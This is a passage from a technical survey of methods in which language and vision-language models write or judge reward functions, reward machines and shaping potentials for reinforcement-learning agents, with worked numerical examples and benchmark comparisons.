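Eureka builds each round on only the best reward from the previous round. Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) argue in *REvolve* that this discards useful rewards too early. Their system keeps a population of rewards, divided into groups called "islands". For each new reward, it picks an island and then one or two parents from it, favouring those with high scores. GPT-4 either changes one component of a single parent or combines the best components of two. The new reward joins the island if it scores at least the island's average, and rewards occasionally move between islands. A mediocre reward with one excellent component can therefore survive long enough to pass that component on.

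The scores came from ten volunteers in each generation, who each compared 20 pairs of videos. REvolve converted their choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A new group of people then rated the final policies. For a running humanoid, REvolve's policy was rated 1586, and the policy from Eureka, which also received human feedback, was rated 1557. A lead of 29 points corresponds to winning about 54% of comparisons. In simulated driving, the lead was 76 points, which corresponds to about 61%. Hazra and colleagues used only two random seeds because training one generation of driving policies took about 50 hours on 16 GPUs. Their automated version, REvolve Auto, uses a task score instead of volunteers, and BIRD tests a version of this kind.

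Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, tried to save training runs. Their system, CARD, writes one reward at a time and stores the trajectories of the policies it has trained. Before it trains on a revised reward, it checks whether that reward ranks the stored successes above the stored failures. The strict condition is

lowest average reward per step among successes > highest average reward per step among failures.

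In practice, the condition only has to hold for a set share of the successes. If a reward fails the check, CARD skips training and prompts the language model for another revision.

CARD compares average reward per step because successful episodes often end early, which leaves failed ones more time to collect reward. But averaging can miss a serious flaw. Under the DoorKey reward that taught an agent to walk in circles, circling earns 0.015 per step, while reaching the goal in 40 steps earns more than 0.023 per step, so the flawed reward would pass CARD's check. A comparison of total rewards, like the one in EvoNav, would detect the flaw.

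In the original tests, though, CARD used only about 14,000 tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) per task, compared with 663,000 for Eureka. Sun and colleagues report that CARD matched or beat Eureka on all 12 tasks.

RF-Agent keeps every reward it has tried and arranges them in a tree, in which the children of a reward are its revisions. It decides what to revise next with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that game-playing programs use to choose moves. Starting at the top, it repeatedly moves to the child with the highest value of

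q + λ [√(2 log(N + 1) / n) + v].

Here q is the child's score, from 0 to 1, and also reflects its descendants' scores. N and n are the numbers of visits to the parent and the child. The language model supplies v, its estimate of how likely the reward is to produce an expert policy. The weight λ falls during the search.

Ignoring v, suppose one child has a score of 1 after eight visits and another has 0.4 after one visit. With λ = 0.5, their totals are 1.38 and 1.47, so RF-Agent explores the weaker child. With λ = 0.2, they are 1.15 and 0.83, so it returns to the stronger one. The language model then receives one of several instructions, such as to change only the weights, borrow parts from the best rewards elsewhere in the tree, or write a structurally different reward.

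### Judges in place of a task score

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) replaced the task score with scores from a vision-language model, which can process images as well as text. In this system, RDA, the model splits the instruction into subtasks and writes a reward with a component for each. After training, it receives videos of every policy, scores each subtask from 0 to 1 and explains the scores. RDA selects the reward with the highest average score, then revises both the code and the list of subtasks.

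In one task, a humanoid had to walk behind a package, keep contact with it and push it to a target. An early policy moved the package by leaning its torso against it. The judge scored the subtask of placing both hands on the package at 0.5 and described the contact as weak. In the next version of the code, the model multiplied the reward for moving the package forward by the lower of the two hands' contact values. If only one hand touches the package, the average contact is 0.5 but the lower value is 0, so the humanoid gets no reward from that component.

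RDA's rating for how well the robot followed the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over five rounds, compared with 0.28 for Eureka. The success rate reached 100% while the rating was still low, so a search guided only by success rate would have had nothing left to improve. Across four humanoid tasks, RDA's average rating was 0.70 and Eureka's was 0.47, but RDA's success rate of 42% was slightly lower than Eureka's.

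However, the ratings came from GPT-4.1, and RDA's own judge was GPT-5. Lee and colleagues therefore optimized for the judgments of one vision-language model and measured the result with another from the same company, which may well miss the same things.

If the DoorKey agent must also return the key, a user of RDA only has to add a sentence to the instruction, provided the judge can see where the key started and ended up. A user of Eureka would also have to rewrite the task score.

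In LEARN-Opt, Cardenoso and Caarls had language models write both the rewards and the performance measures. The model chooses a measure and writes code that calculates it from numerical records of states and actions, rather than from videos, and ranks the candidates. LEARN-Opt picks the winner by a vote among three such programs.

Cardenoso and Caarls ran ten LEARN-Opt searches on each of five robot-control tasks with GPT-4.1 nano, a small model. With new random seeds, the rewards from these searches did worse on average than the simulator's default reward on every task. The best of the ten beat the default on four tasks and Eureka's best on three. But the researchers used their own task scores to pick the best of the ten, and a user of an unsupervised method would not have those scores. When they also gave LEARN-Opt the scores during the search, the average speed of a four-legged robot rose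 from 5.30 to 7.01, which is about the speed it reached with the default reward.

### One loop and one budget

BIRD reproduces 14 methods, from the exhaustive search of Singh and colleagues to RDA, but does not include LEARN-Opt. A short configuration file describes each method by its choices at every stage of the same loop: generating rewards, checking them, training policies, evaluating them and selecting the winners. Methods that share a choice run the same code for it, so small differences in programming can't affect the comparison. The framework has more than 300 settings.

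The researchers compared six methods. Besides Eureka and the four above, they included R*, which extends Eureka by moving components between stored rewards and refitting the numbers in them. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Every method except CARD proposed eight candidates in each of five rounds, which was a change for most of them:

| Method | Model in its own paper | Policies trained per search there | Policies trained per search in BIRD |
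|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | GPT-4 | 80 | 40 |
| REvolve | GPT-4 Turbo | 112 | 40 |
| CARD | GPT-4 Turbo | up to 3 | 4 |
| RF-Agent | GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4o | 80 or 512 | 40 |
| RDA | GPT-5 | 20 or 40 | 40 |

The 21 tasks came from four sets of environments. Meta-World supplied ten tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer, and MuJoCo supplied five simple control tasks. In the four Assistax tasks, a robot cares for a patient, for example by feeding them or scratching an itch. The two HumanoidBench tasks were walking and crawling. For each method, the researchers ran ten searches on each Meta-World and MuJoCo task and five on each of the other tasks.

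Equal conditions may still suit some methods better than others. RF-Agent's tree has less opportunity to help with 40 candidates than with 512, and REvolve used three islands instead of 13. The supervised methods also received slightly different information from set to set. They ranked candidates by success on Meta-World, but on the other three sets they used the return from the reference reward, the hand-written reward that comes with the environment. The language model could not see that reward's code, but its choices still depended on the returns.

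### REvolve ahead, the others close together

REvolve did best on every set except HumanoidBench, where RDA was ahead. Among the other methods, none consistently beat another by more than the statistical uncertainty. CARD used about a tenth of the training steps and did worse, but by less than one would expect with so few.

RF-Agent had beaten both Eureka and REvolve in its own paper. A stronger language model may explain part of the change, because good first attempts leave less for the search to improve. Gao and colleagues reported that RF-Agent's lead over Eureka fell from 1.07 with GPT-4o-mini to 0.68 with GPT-4o. The BIRD experiments don't test this explanation, since the researchers did not vary the model that wrote the rewards.

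Later rounds added less and less. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* suggests this is likely because most of the rewards are weighted sums, and after the first round the language model mainly adjusts the weights. As further evidence, the researchers measured how far each round's best reward was from the reference reward.

### The EPIC distance between rewards

Comparing the numbers that two rewards produce can be misleading. Doubling a reward or adding a potential-based term changes the numbers but not the optimal policies. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, defined a distance that ignores both changes, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It first replaces each reward R with

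C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where E is the average over randomly chosen states S and S′ and a random action A. Suppose someone adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to R. This raises the first term by that amount, but the average changes by Φ(s) − γΦ(s′), so C stays the same. The parts that contain the average potential also cancel.

The second step takes a sample of transitions and calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards. The distance is

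√((1 − ρ) / 2).

It is 0 for rewards that correlate perfectly, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change a correlation, so scale has no effect.

BIRD calculated this distance for Eureka, RDA, CARD and a method from the racing game Gran Turismo, using transitions from competent policies. On Meta-World, the generated rewards were between 0.2 and 0.3 from the reference reward, while random rewards were at 0.65. A distance of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of 0.92. Five rounds of revision didn't bring the rewards closer to the reference. Across 40 combinations of method and task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose in ten. On MuJoCo, only CARD's rewards moved closer on average.

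These results don't directly show that later rounds only adjust weights, because each distance is measured from the reference, not from the previous round's reward. Two rewards that are both 0.2 from the reference can be up to 0.4 apart, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.68. The language model could therefore have rewritten a reward substantially without changing its distance from the reference. The team's explanation is plausible, but testing it would require comparing rewards from successive rounds.

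A small distance also says little about how well a policy will do. Gleave and colleagues proved that if an agent follows a policy that is optimal for the wrong reward, it loses at most

16K‖R‖ D / (1 − γ)

in return, where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward, and K measures how well the sample covers the transitions of both optimal policies. But under the same assumptions, the loss can never exceed 2K‖R‖ / (1 − γ). The theorem therefore adds information only when D is below 1/8, and all the averages for BIRD's methods were larger. The sample is a problem too. It came from competent policies, so it may contain none of the states in which a reward has a loophole.

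Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, criticized EPIC more broadly. They wanted a distance that limits the loss for any pair of policies, not only optimal ones, and proved that EPIC doesn't provide this. Their alternative does, but unlike EPIC, it depends on the environment's transition probabilities.

In BIRD, distance from the reference reward was almost unrelated to the benchmark score, with correlations of −0.08 on Meta-World and 0.08 on MuJoCo. As in the original Eureka experiments, a reward could work well without resembling the one a person wrote.

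### Thirty design choices and two new recipes

The researchers then tested 30 individual design choices by adding them to Eureka, RDA and CARD where they applied. They used nine tasks and five random seeds. Only four choices clearly helped:

- judging a policy at the point in training where it earned the most from its own reward, rather than at the end
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
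- ranking candidates by task success
- including the last four turns of the conversation in the prompt.

With 30 tests at this level of certainty, about one choice could look helpful by chance. Some of the other 26 may have benefits too small to detect with only nine tasks. Still, several choices that their inventors considered central showed no clear benefit, including islands, splitting the task into subtasks, and feedback on each component of the reward.

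Eureka's results were also similar on seven of the ten Meta-World tasks whether it generated all 16 candidates at once or over several rounds. On the other three tasks, which were harder, a single round did worst, so feedback helped.

The team next tried to build a better method from simple parts. Starting from RDA, they tested 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks that the published methods had not solved. The resulting method, ERA-U, adds five design choices to RDA. The language model explains its design before writing the code, the system judges each policy at its best point in training, and the judge gives a finer score and receives the simulator's numbers as well as the video. The search also keeps its best reward until another beats it. ERA-U's task success was 0.21 higher than RDA's.

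It isn't clear which change produced this lead. Configuration 22, two steps earlier, was only 0.01 better than RDA. The final version added a step that selects the best point in training, but it also had a larger budget and no longer stopped training early. ERA-U is unsupervised when it runs, although the researchers used task scores to decide which configurations to develop.

ERA-S follows the same recipe but ranks candidates by the reference reward instead of the judge's opinion. The researchers did no further tuning. To rank all the methods, they compared every run of each method with every run of each other method on the same task and counted the higher score as a win. ERA-S came first and ERA-U second. The order stayed the same when they left out every task they had used during development, so the two recipes' lead did not come only from tuning on those tasks. ERA-S had the highest average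 on nine of the 20 tasks, and older methods led on seven.

### What people saw in the videos

To find out whether high scores meant good behaviour, two of the researchers watched 257 clips of trained policies. They rated how fully each policy completed its task and how natural its behaviour looked, without knowing which method had produced it. The table compares their completion ratings with the environment's own score, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

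| Environments | Clips | Average score | Average human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

On Assistax, the raters' judgments were more favorable than the scores, probably because the raters could not see whether the robot's tool was touching the patient. Videos don't show force either, and the reference reward can miss it too. One policy for scratching an itch did well on that reward even though it at one point pressed on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

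On HumanoidBench, nine of the 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, but the raters judged all nine unnatural. The robots flailed forward instead of walking or crawling as a person would.

Such strange behaviour might come from the training algorithm rather than the reward. To check, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped along facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much reward as the learned policies. The hand-written reward was therefore open to reward hacking, and a supervised search that ranks candidates by their return under this reward does not select against such behaviour.

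A higher benchmark score shows that a method found rewards from which this training algorithm learned to score better. On Meta-World, where the score mostly agrees with what people see, a higher score is good evidence of progress. On HumanoidBench it is weak evidence, because a stronger search might only find more rewards that teach the agent to score well by flailing.

The study is small, and both raters knew its purpose. They agreed well on completion (a correlation of 0.83 over only 24 clips that both rated) but less well on naturalness (0.54 over only 17). Adding naturalness to a task score would first require defining it for a robot arm. The naturalness result for humanoids is more reliable, since 70 of the 73 ratings were the lowest possible.

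An automated judge doesn't solve the problem yet. The vision-language model was about as accurate as the human raters on poor policies, but on high-scoring ones its ratings differed from the benchmark score by 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for people. Its ratings may therefore stop guiding unsupervised methods reliably just as their policies become good. The model also scored some clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome. The researchers noticed this only when they watched the clips themselves, and had to render the clips again.

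## Reward machines written by language models

The methods that BIRD compares all produce free-form reward code. To find out what such code rewards, a person has to work through its formulas or train an agent on it. A language model can also write a reward machine, which lists the stages of a task and the events that separate them. The designer still describes the task in ordinary words, and the learning algorithm can use the stages.

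### From a description to a machine

*ARM-FM* (Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to write reward machines for MiniGrid, a Minecraft-like game and a simulated robot arm. For the MiniGrid task DoorKey, the first prompt contains a description of the grid, the mission and the agent's actions, with instructions to use as few machine states as possible and to set rewards that guide the agent to the goal. A second prompt sets up a critic, which checks the machine for missing events, unreachable states and rewards that an agent could exploit. The first model then revises the machine. Another pair of prompts produces and checks a Python function for each event, and these functions together form the labelling function. A person can replace the critic in any round.

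After three rounds, the machine for DoorKey needed no human correction:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | has key | u₁ | 0.2 |
| u₁ | door open | u₂ | 0.3 |
| u₁ | no longer has key | u₀ | −0.2 |
| u₂ | at goal | u₃ (finished) | 1.0 |

The agent receives these rewards in addition to the environment's own. It learns from pairs of environment state and machine state, without the counterfactual experiences of CRM.

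If the agent must also return the key to its original square, the designer can add a sentence to the mission. As with Eureka, though, the generated code can't detect the key's return unless the environment stores that square.

### Two doors and one policy

In UnlockToUnlock, a harder MiniGrid task, the agent needs a yellow key to open the first door and a red key from the room behind it to open the second. GPT-4o's machine for this task was:

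| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | has yellow key | u₁ | 0.1 |
| u₁ | yellow door open | u₂ | 0.2 |
| u₁ | lost yellow key | u₀ | −0.1 |
| u₂ | has red key | u₃ | 0.1 |
| u₃ | red door open | u₄ | 0.2 |
| u₃ | lost red key | u₂ | −0.1 |
| u₄ | entered goal room | u₅ (finished) | 0.3 |
| u₄ | has ball | u₅ (finished) | 1 |

The last two rows conflict. An agent normally has to enter the goal room before it can pick up the ball, but entering the room already moves the machine to its final state, so the agent will rarely receive the reward of 1. Agents learned the task anyway, perhaps because the environment's own reward compensated for the mistake.

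The model also writes a short instruction for each machine state, such as "Pick up a blue key". Another model turns each instruction into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The policy receives this embedding along with the agent's observation. Because "pick up a blue key" and "pick up a red key" have similar embeddings, what the agent learns about fetching one key can help it fetch the other, even in a different task.

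Castanyer and colleagues trained DQN agents on DoorKey grids of several sizes and on three harder tasks (UnlockToUnlock, KeyCorridor and BlockedUnlockPickup), with three random seeds each. Agents with generated reward machines did best on every DoorKey grid. They also solved all three harder tasks, while plain DQN, DQN with a curiosity bonus and a language model that chose the actions itself solved none of them. In the Minecraft-like game, PPO agents with a reward machine learned to collect wood, stone, iron and finally a diamond, while plain PPO made almost no progress. Adding the machine's rewards also raised the success rate on most of the robot-arm tasks.

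None of these comparisons includes a hand-written reward machine or free-form reward code. The results therefore show that GPT-4o can supply useful intermediate rewards, but not that its machines are better than either alternative.

To test the embeddings, the researchers trained a single policy on up to ten tasks at once in XLand-MiniGrid, a collection of randomly generated grid tasks. With ten tasks, success remained high only when agents received both the machine's rewards and the embeddings. In another test, an agent trained on two tasks solved a third without further training. The third task combined subtasks similar to ones the agent had already practised, and the test covered only this combination, so the result is weak evidence of broader transfer.

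### Wrong transitions and missing events

A language model can write a reward machine that is almost correct but defines the wrong task. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models translate each of four grid tasks into a reward machine five times. The reasoning model o3 made no mistakes. GPT-4o was right every time on three tasks but wrong every time on the fourth, in which the agent must visit both red objects, then both blue, then both green. The researchers' own machine for that task has 10 states and 18 transitions. Each of GPT-4o's versions had one wrong transition, which changed the reward function.

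*RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) gives the model less to write at once. The model first reads all the tasks for an environment and writes one shared list of events. It then splits each task into independent subtasks and writes a small machine for each, and a program combines these into one. For the task of opening a drawer and a window, the model might write two machines, each with the states "locked", "unlocked" and "open". The combined machine has a state for each of the nine pairs of states, so it accepts the steps in any workable order without the model having to list them all.

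They tested this with Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, on 12 tasks with ten runs per task:

| What the model wrote | Correct machines |
|---|---|
| Subtask machines, using an expert's list of events | 120 of 120 |
| One machine for the whole task, using an expert's list | 87 of 120 |
| Both the list of events and the subtask machines | 114 of 120 |

A machine counted as correct if it accepted the same minimal event sequences of up to 15 steps as an expert's machine. Most of the errors in the second row came from three robot tasks whose steps have several valid orders, on which the model failed in all 30 runs. The six failures in the last row were malformed machines (for example, with two conflicting transitions for the same event), which a program can detect without knowing the task.

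However, the prompts gave the model considerable help. In one environment, they included guidance that picking up an object is irreversible and that tasks with a strict order therefore need a failure transition for every wrong pick-up. A user with a new environment would have to write similar guidance.

A reward machine can also lack an event it needs. In UnlockPickup, GPT-4o's first machine had no transition for dropping the key. If the agent dropped it, the machine would have stayed in the stage for opening the door even though the agent no longer had the key. A person pointed this out, and the model added the transition. The published machine for KeyCorridor ends when the locked door opens, although the agent still has to pick up the object behind it, so only the environment's own reward covers that last step.

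### Recognising events in images

The Python functions in ARM-FM check conditions, such as whether the agent is carrying a key, by reading the simulator's internal state, which a robot with a camera cannot access.

Li and colleagues train a neural network to recognise the events instead. For a grid with coloured triangles and circles, they recorded 5,000 random trajectories of 100 steps each. A program labelled every step with five facts, such as whether the agent was on a red object. For a simulated robot arm with two drawers and three boxes, they recorded 350 trajectories by controlling the arm themselves. The trained network can serve as the labelling function for any machine that uses the same events.

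With this network, agents succeeded in 94% to 100% of attempts at the three grid tasks that had a definite end. The robot arm learned to pick up all three boxes in order, even though the researchers had handled at most one box in each recording. The arm needed extra rewards for progress towards each event, because random movements almost never open a drawer or lift a box.

For comparison, Li and colleagues trained another network on the same recordings to predict each task's reward directly. With the robot arm, agents received high rewards from this network but almost none according to the correct labels. Learning a few simple events and combining them by fixed rules was more reliable than learning what each complete task looks like.

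Parac and Ardon use a vision-language model, Gemma 4, for most of the labelling. They give it recorded images and a question about each event, such as whether the drawer is open. They then train a small network to reproduce its answers, since querying Gemma at every step of training would be too slow.

In the grid, 99.6% of Gemma's labels were correct. In a more realistic robot scene, it was about as accurate for the locks and the position of a cube, but much less accurate for the drawer and window. Its published precision and recall imply that it labelled the drawer as open in about a third of the images where the drawer was closed. It labelled the window as fully open in 40% of the images where the window was fully open and 30% of those where it wasn't, so these labels gave very little information about the window's actual state.

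### One false "door open" label

Suppose an agent in DoorKey is using GPT-4o's machine, and a camera-based detector wrongly reports "door open". If the agent hasn't found the key, the machine is in u₀, where only "has key" matters, so the report has no effect. If the machine is in u₁, the agent receives a reward of 0.3 and the machine moves to u₂. The policy then receives the instruction for reaching the goal, which is still behind a closed door. The machine has no transition back to u₁, so the agent gets no reward from the machine if it later opens the door.

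Training could make the false report more frequent, because if looking at the door from a certain angle triggers it, the agent can learn to seek out that angle. But the agent can collect the 0.3 reward only once per episode, whereas reward code that gave a bonus on every step with an open door would let it collect the bonus repeatedly.

Parac and Ardon limit the damage by keeping a probability for each machine state, called a belief. After each report, they update it by the rule

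new belief in u′ ∝ Σ (old belief in u) × P(the machine moves from u to u′ and the detector gives this report),

where the sum runs over all machine states u. The second factor depends on how often the detector is wrong and on which events are possible in each state.

For the DoorKey example, suppose the detector recognises an open door 90% of the time and reports a closed door as open 5% of the time. The agent has the key, the chance of the door opening on any one step is 2%, and an open door stays open. When the first "open" report arrives, the two explanations have these weights:

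- the door really opened: 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018
- the report is false: 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049

The belief in u₂ is therefore 0.018 / 0.067, or 27%. The agent's reward is the change in the total it is expected to have earned from the machine so far. It has 0.2 for the key, and the door is worth another 0.3:

| Report | Belief in u₂ | Expected total | Reward for this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before the error) | 0% | 0.20 | |
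| "open" (false) | 27% | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| "closed" | 4% | 0.21 | −0.07 |

The agent receives much less than 0.3 for the false report and loses most of it one step later. If the second report is also "open", however, the belief rises to 88%. The calculation treats each report as independent evidence, but a misleading camera angle is likely to cause the same mistake in many images in a row. In the robot scene, Gemma labelled only every tenth image and a program filled in the labels between them, so one mistake could easily affect several neighbouring steps.

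### Training with imperfect labels

Most of Parac and Ardon's experiments used offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from fixed recordings without acting in the environment. They gave the agents events and reward machines written by an expert instead of generated ones, so these experiments tested the labels but not the whole process from a written request to a policy.

The three baselines had no machine. One imitated the recordings, while the other two had Gemma estimate progress on the whole task or judge when it was complete. Agents with machines did better than all three on every one of the 12 tasks. The robot tasks show how much the false labels mattered:

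| Task | Best baseline | Machine, labels taken as true | Machine with beliefs | Machine with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 73% | 59% | 98% | 98% |
| Close and lock both | 10% | 16% | 53% | 97% |
| Put cube in drawer | 6% | 84% | 87% | 86% |
| Put cube in drawer, open window | 2% | 53% | 73% | 72% |

Using beliefs compensated for nearly all the labelling errors in three of the four tasks. This is surprising for the two tasks that involve opening the window, because the labels for that step were so poor. The machines used with beliefs had extra states for unlocking the drawer and window, which Gemma recognised well, and these states probably provided much of the guidance. The agents that treated labels as true lacked these states, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of beliefs.

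The second task was harder because it required recognising when the drawer and window were closed. Switching to a different offline learning algorithm, with the same labels, raised the success rate from 53% to 92%, so the choice of algorithm mattered almost as much as the quality of the labels.

In a cleaner test of beliefs, Parac and Ardon used the grid task with the strict order of colours, starting with correct labels and flipping each one with a fixed probability. When they flipped 2% of labels, agents that took the labels as true succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 79% for those that used beliefs. At 5%, the figures were 16% and 52%. The method needs an estimate of the detector's error rates, which requires some correctly labelled recordings. Assuming half the true error rate did not reduce success, but when 5% of labels were flipped, assuming twice the true rate reduced it to 0.

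In the online experiments, PPO agents learned by acting in the grid. By the end of training, those with Gemma's labels did as well as agents whose detector had learned from correct labels. Gemma made almost no mistakes in the grid, so this result is only weak evidence of how well its labels would work for harder images.

### Machines inferred from experience

A program can also work out a machine from what happens to the agent, without a language model. Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, did this for the office grid in which agents deliver coffee and mail. Their method, Prob-IRM, records the reported events in each episode, the probability that each report is true, and whether the episode ended in success, failure or neither. It then proceeds as follows:

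1. It samples possible sequences of true events from the recorded probabilities.
2. A logic program searches for the machine with the lowest cost, which is the length of its rules plus a penalty for each sampled sequence whose outcome it gets wrong.
3. The agent trains with this machine, using beliefs and a potential-based shaping reward.
4. If the machine predicts the outcomes of new episodes poorly, the program infers another one and the agent starts learning again from scratch.

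*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* also samples possible event sequences from noisy records.

Agents with inferred machines often performed about as well as agents with hand-written ones after a similar number of episodes. The exceptions were the noisiest version of the coffee-and-mail task and the two noisiest versions of a task with four locations. These tests added noise to only some of the sensors. When all the sensors in the coffee task were noisy, the method worked reliably as long as their reports were true at least 75% of the time. At 50%, the experiments did not finish within 24 hours. Parać and colleagues list machines with more than seven states as a goal for future work, so the 10-state machine that GPT-4o got wrong would probably be too large for the method.

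Unlike a generated machine, an inferred one has to agree with the outcomes of real episodes. But the program can infer a machine only if the environment already reports success and the agent has succeeded at least once. In DoorKey, an episode succeeds exactly when the agent reaches the goal, so the shortest machine that fits the data needs only the event "goal". It leaves out the key and the door, and the agent's reward is as sparse as before. GPT-4o included both stages because the task description mentions them.

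### Guarantees and human checking

If the labels are correct and the Q-values are stored in a table, the convergence result for reward machines also applies to generated ones, so training converges to an optimal policy for the machine as written, including any mistakes in it. No theorem shows that a generated machine matches the request. Parac and Ardon could count the correct machines only because experts had already written machines to compare them with.

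Castanyer and colleagues make the stronger claim that their machines preserve the optimal policies of the original task. They assume that no loop has a positive total reward and that the final reward is larger than the total the agent can earn before it. The UnlockToUnlock machine doesn't meet the second condition, since entering the goal room gives 0.3 and the earlier stages give 0.6. Even when both conditions hold, the claim can fail if later rewards are discounted.

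For example, suppose a version of DoorKey has one key near the start and another beside the door. With the near key, the agent has the key on step 2, opens the door on step 17 and reaches the goal on step 20. With the far key, it does these on steps 15, 16 and 19. At γ = 0.99, the machine's rewards give a return of 1.28 for the near key and 1.27 for the far one, so the slower route is optimal. This takes the agent only one extra step, and it still solves the task. Deriving the intermediate rewards from a potential function would leave the optimal policy unchanged.

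A readable machine makes some properties easy to check. In the DoorKey table, a reader can see that every path to u₃ passes through the key, the door and the goal in that order. A program could also check this, and Castanyer and colleagues suggest formal verification as future work. Li and colleagues argue that auditors could read, simulate and verify a machine before anyone uses it.

There is little evidence that people catch errors this way. Castanyer and colleagues list seven groups of tasks, and people had to intervene in three of them. They added the event for dropping the key in UnlockPickup, asked for more intermediate rewards in KeyCorridor, and rescaled the rewards for the robot arm. Agents controlling the arm had learned to grasp an object without moving it to its target, which is easier to notice in a trained agent than in a list of rewards.

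Some errors remained in the published machines. Besides the conflict in UnlockToUnlock, the machine for the Minecraft-like game assigns its rewards for stone, iron and diamond to transitions it doesn't contain. This may be a misprint, since the agents learned the whole sequence. Neither Castanyer and colleagues nor Li and colleagues measured how often people miss such mistakes, or whether people find more of them in a machine than in ordinary reward code.

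## Potential functions supplied by language and vision models

When a language model writes a reward machine, any mistake becomes part of the agent's objective. A designer can limit the damage by having the model only estimate how promising each state is. The potential-based formula then turns these estimates into shaping rewards, which the designer adds to a task reward that is already correct. In theory, bad estimates can slow learning but cannot change which policies are optimal. In practice, this guarantee depends on how the program collects and stores the model's answers.

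### Scores from a prompt

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, combine a language model that plans with a PPO agent that acts. A program describes the current state in a short caption. From the caption and the task, the model writes a plan of at most 12 subgoals, such as "pick up the key". A second prompt contains one subgoal and a caption, and the model replies with a number from 0 to 1 for how close the agent is to completing that subgoal. The program clamps the reply, so anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1. The potential is

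Φ(s, g) = c × score(s, g),

where g is the current subgoal and c is a positive constant.

A separate check determines when a subgoal is complete and moves the agent to the next one. The model writes a new plan at regular intervals and when the agent has spent too many steps on one subgoal.

Hounwanou and colleagues apply the 1999 theorem to pairs of state and subgoal. They conclude that any bounded potential leaves the optimal policies unchanged, however wrong the scores are. They also tried four potentials on a task with three states. The best policy was the same each time, even when the potential's values were 10 to 20 times as large as the task's rewards. Those potentials were fixed numbers, though, and a language model may give the same state different scores at different times.

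### One state with two scores

In the three-step version of the key task, γ is 0.9 and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. Suppose the model scores the state "has key" at 0.6 when the agent enters it and at 0.4 when the agent leaves it. It scores the start at 0 and the open door at 0.8 every time, and the program sets the potential at the goal to 0.

| Step | Shaping reward | Discounted to the start |
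|---|---|---|
| Pick up the key | 0.9 × 0.6 − 0 = 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Open the door | 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.32 | 0.288 |
| Reach the goal | 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 | −0.648 |
| Total | | 0.18 |

The total should be 0. The extra 0.18 is the difference between the two scores, discounted by one step. With the task reward, finishing has a return of 0.81 + 0.18 = 0.99.

An agent that picks up the key and then stands still does better. On every further step, the potential of "has key" is 0.4 when the agent leaves the state and 0.6 when it enters it again, so the shaping reward is 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.14. The agent's return is 0.54 + 0.9 × 0.14 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.80, so the optimal policy is now to hold the key forever.

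Storing the score from each arrival and subtracting that same number on the next step fixes the problem. Opening the door then gives 0.72 − 0.6 = 0.12, and the discounted total is 0.54 + 0.108 − 0.648 = 0. Standing still gives −0.06 per step, and its total is also 0. The model may score the state differently on a later visit, because invariance also holds for potentials that change over time. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends this invariance to potentials that depend on the whole history of states. Storing scores also reduces calls to the model from two per step to one.

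Random variation in a state's score does not change the ranking of policies if the scores on entering and leaving the state have the same average, because the errors cancel in expectation, although the noise makes learning harder. A systematic difference between the two scores can change the ranking. This could arise if the model saw the two states of a transition side by side as "before" and "after" and tended to favour one position.

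### Changing subgoals

Another difference in the published algorithm is systematic. The algorithm scores both states of a step for the same subgoal, so when the subgoal changes, the next step subtracts a score for the new subgoal instead of the old one.

Suppose the model gives 0.2 for a subgoal the agent has just started and 1 for a completed one. Picking up the key then earns a bonus of 0.9 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.7. The subgoal changes to "open the door", so the next step subtracts 0.2 instead of 1. The proof requires the terms to cancel, but here they don't, so the agent keeps a bonus for every subgoal it completes.

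If the agent can also drop the key, this bonus can create a loop. Dropping it reduces the score for opening the door to 0, so the shaping reward is −0.2. If the model immediately writes a new plan that starts with the key, the agent can earn 0.7 again. Repeating this forever gives a return of (0.7 − 0.9 × 0.2) / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.74, compared with 1.98 for finishing the task. If the model replans only every 1,000 steps, the loop is worth very little, but the guarantee still doesn't hold.

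The program can restore it by scoring the new state for the next subgoal. But each new subgoal starts again at 0.2, so picking up the key then gives 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.02, and the encouragement disappears. The program can solve this by adding the number of completed subgoals to the score. If it then divides the sum by three, the potentials become 0.07, 0.4 and 0.73, and picking up the key gives about 0.29.

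### Endings and unusable answers

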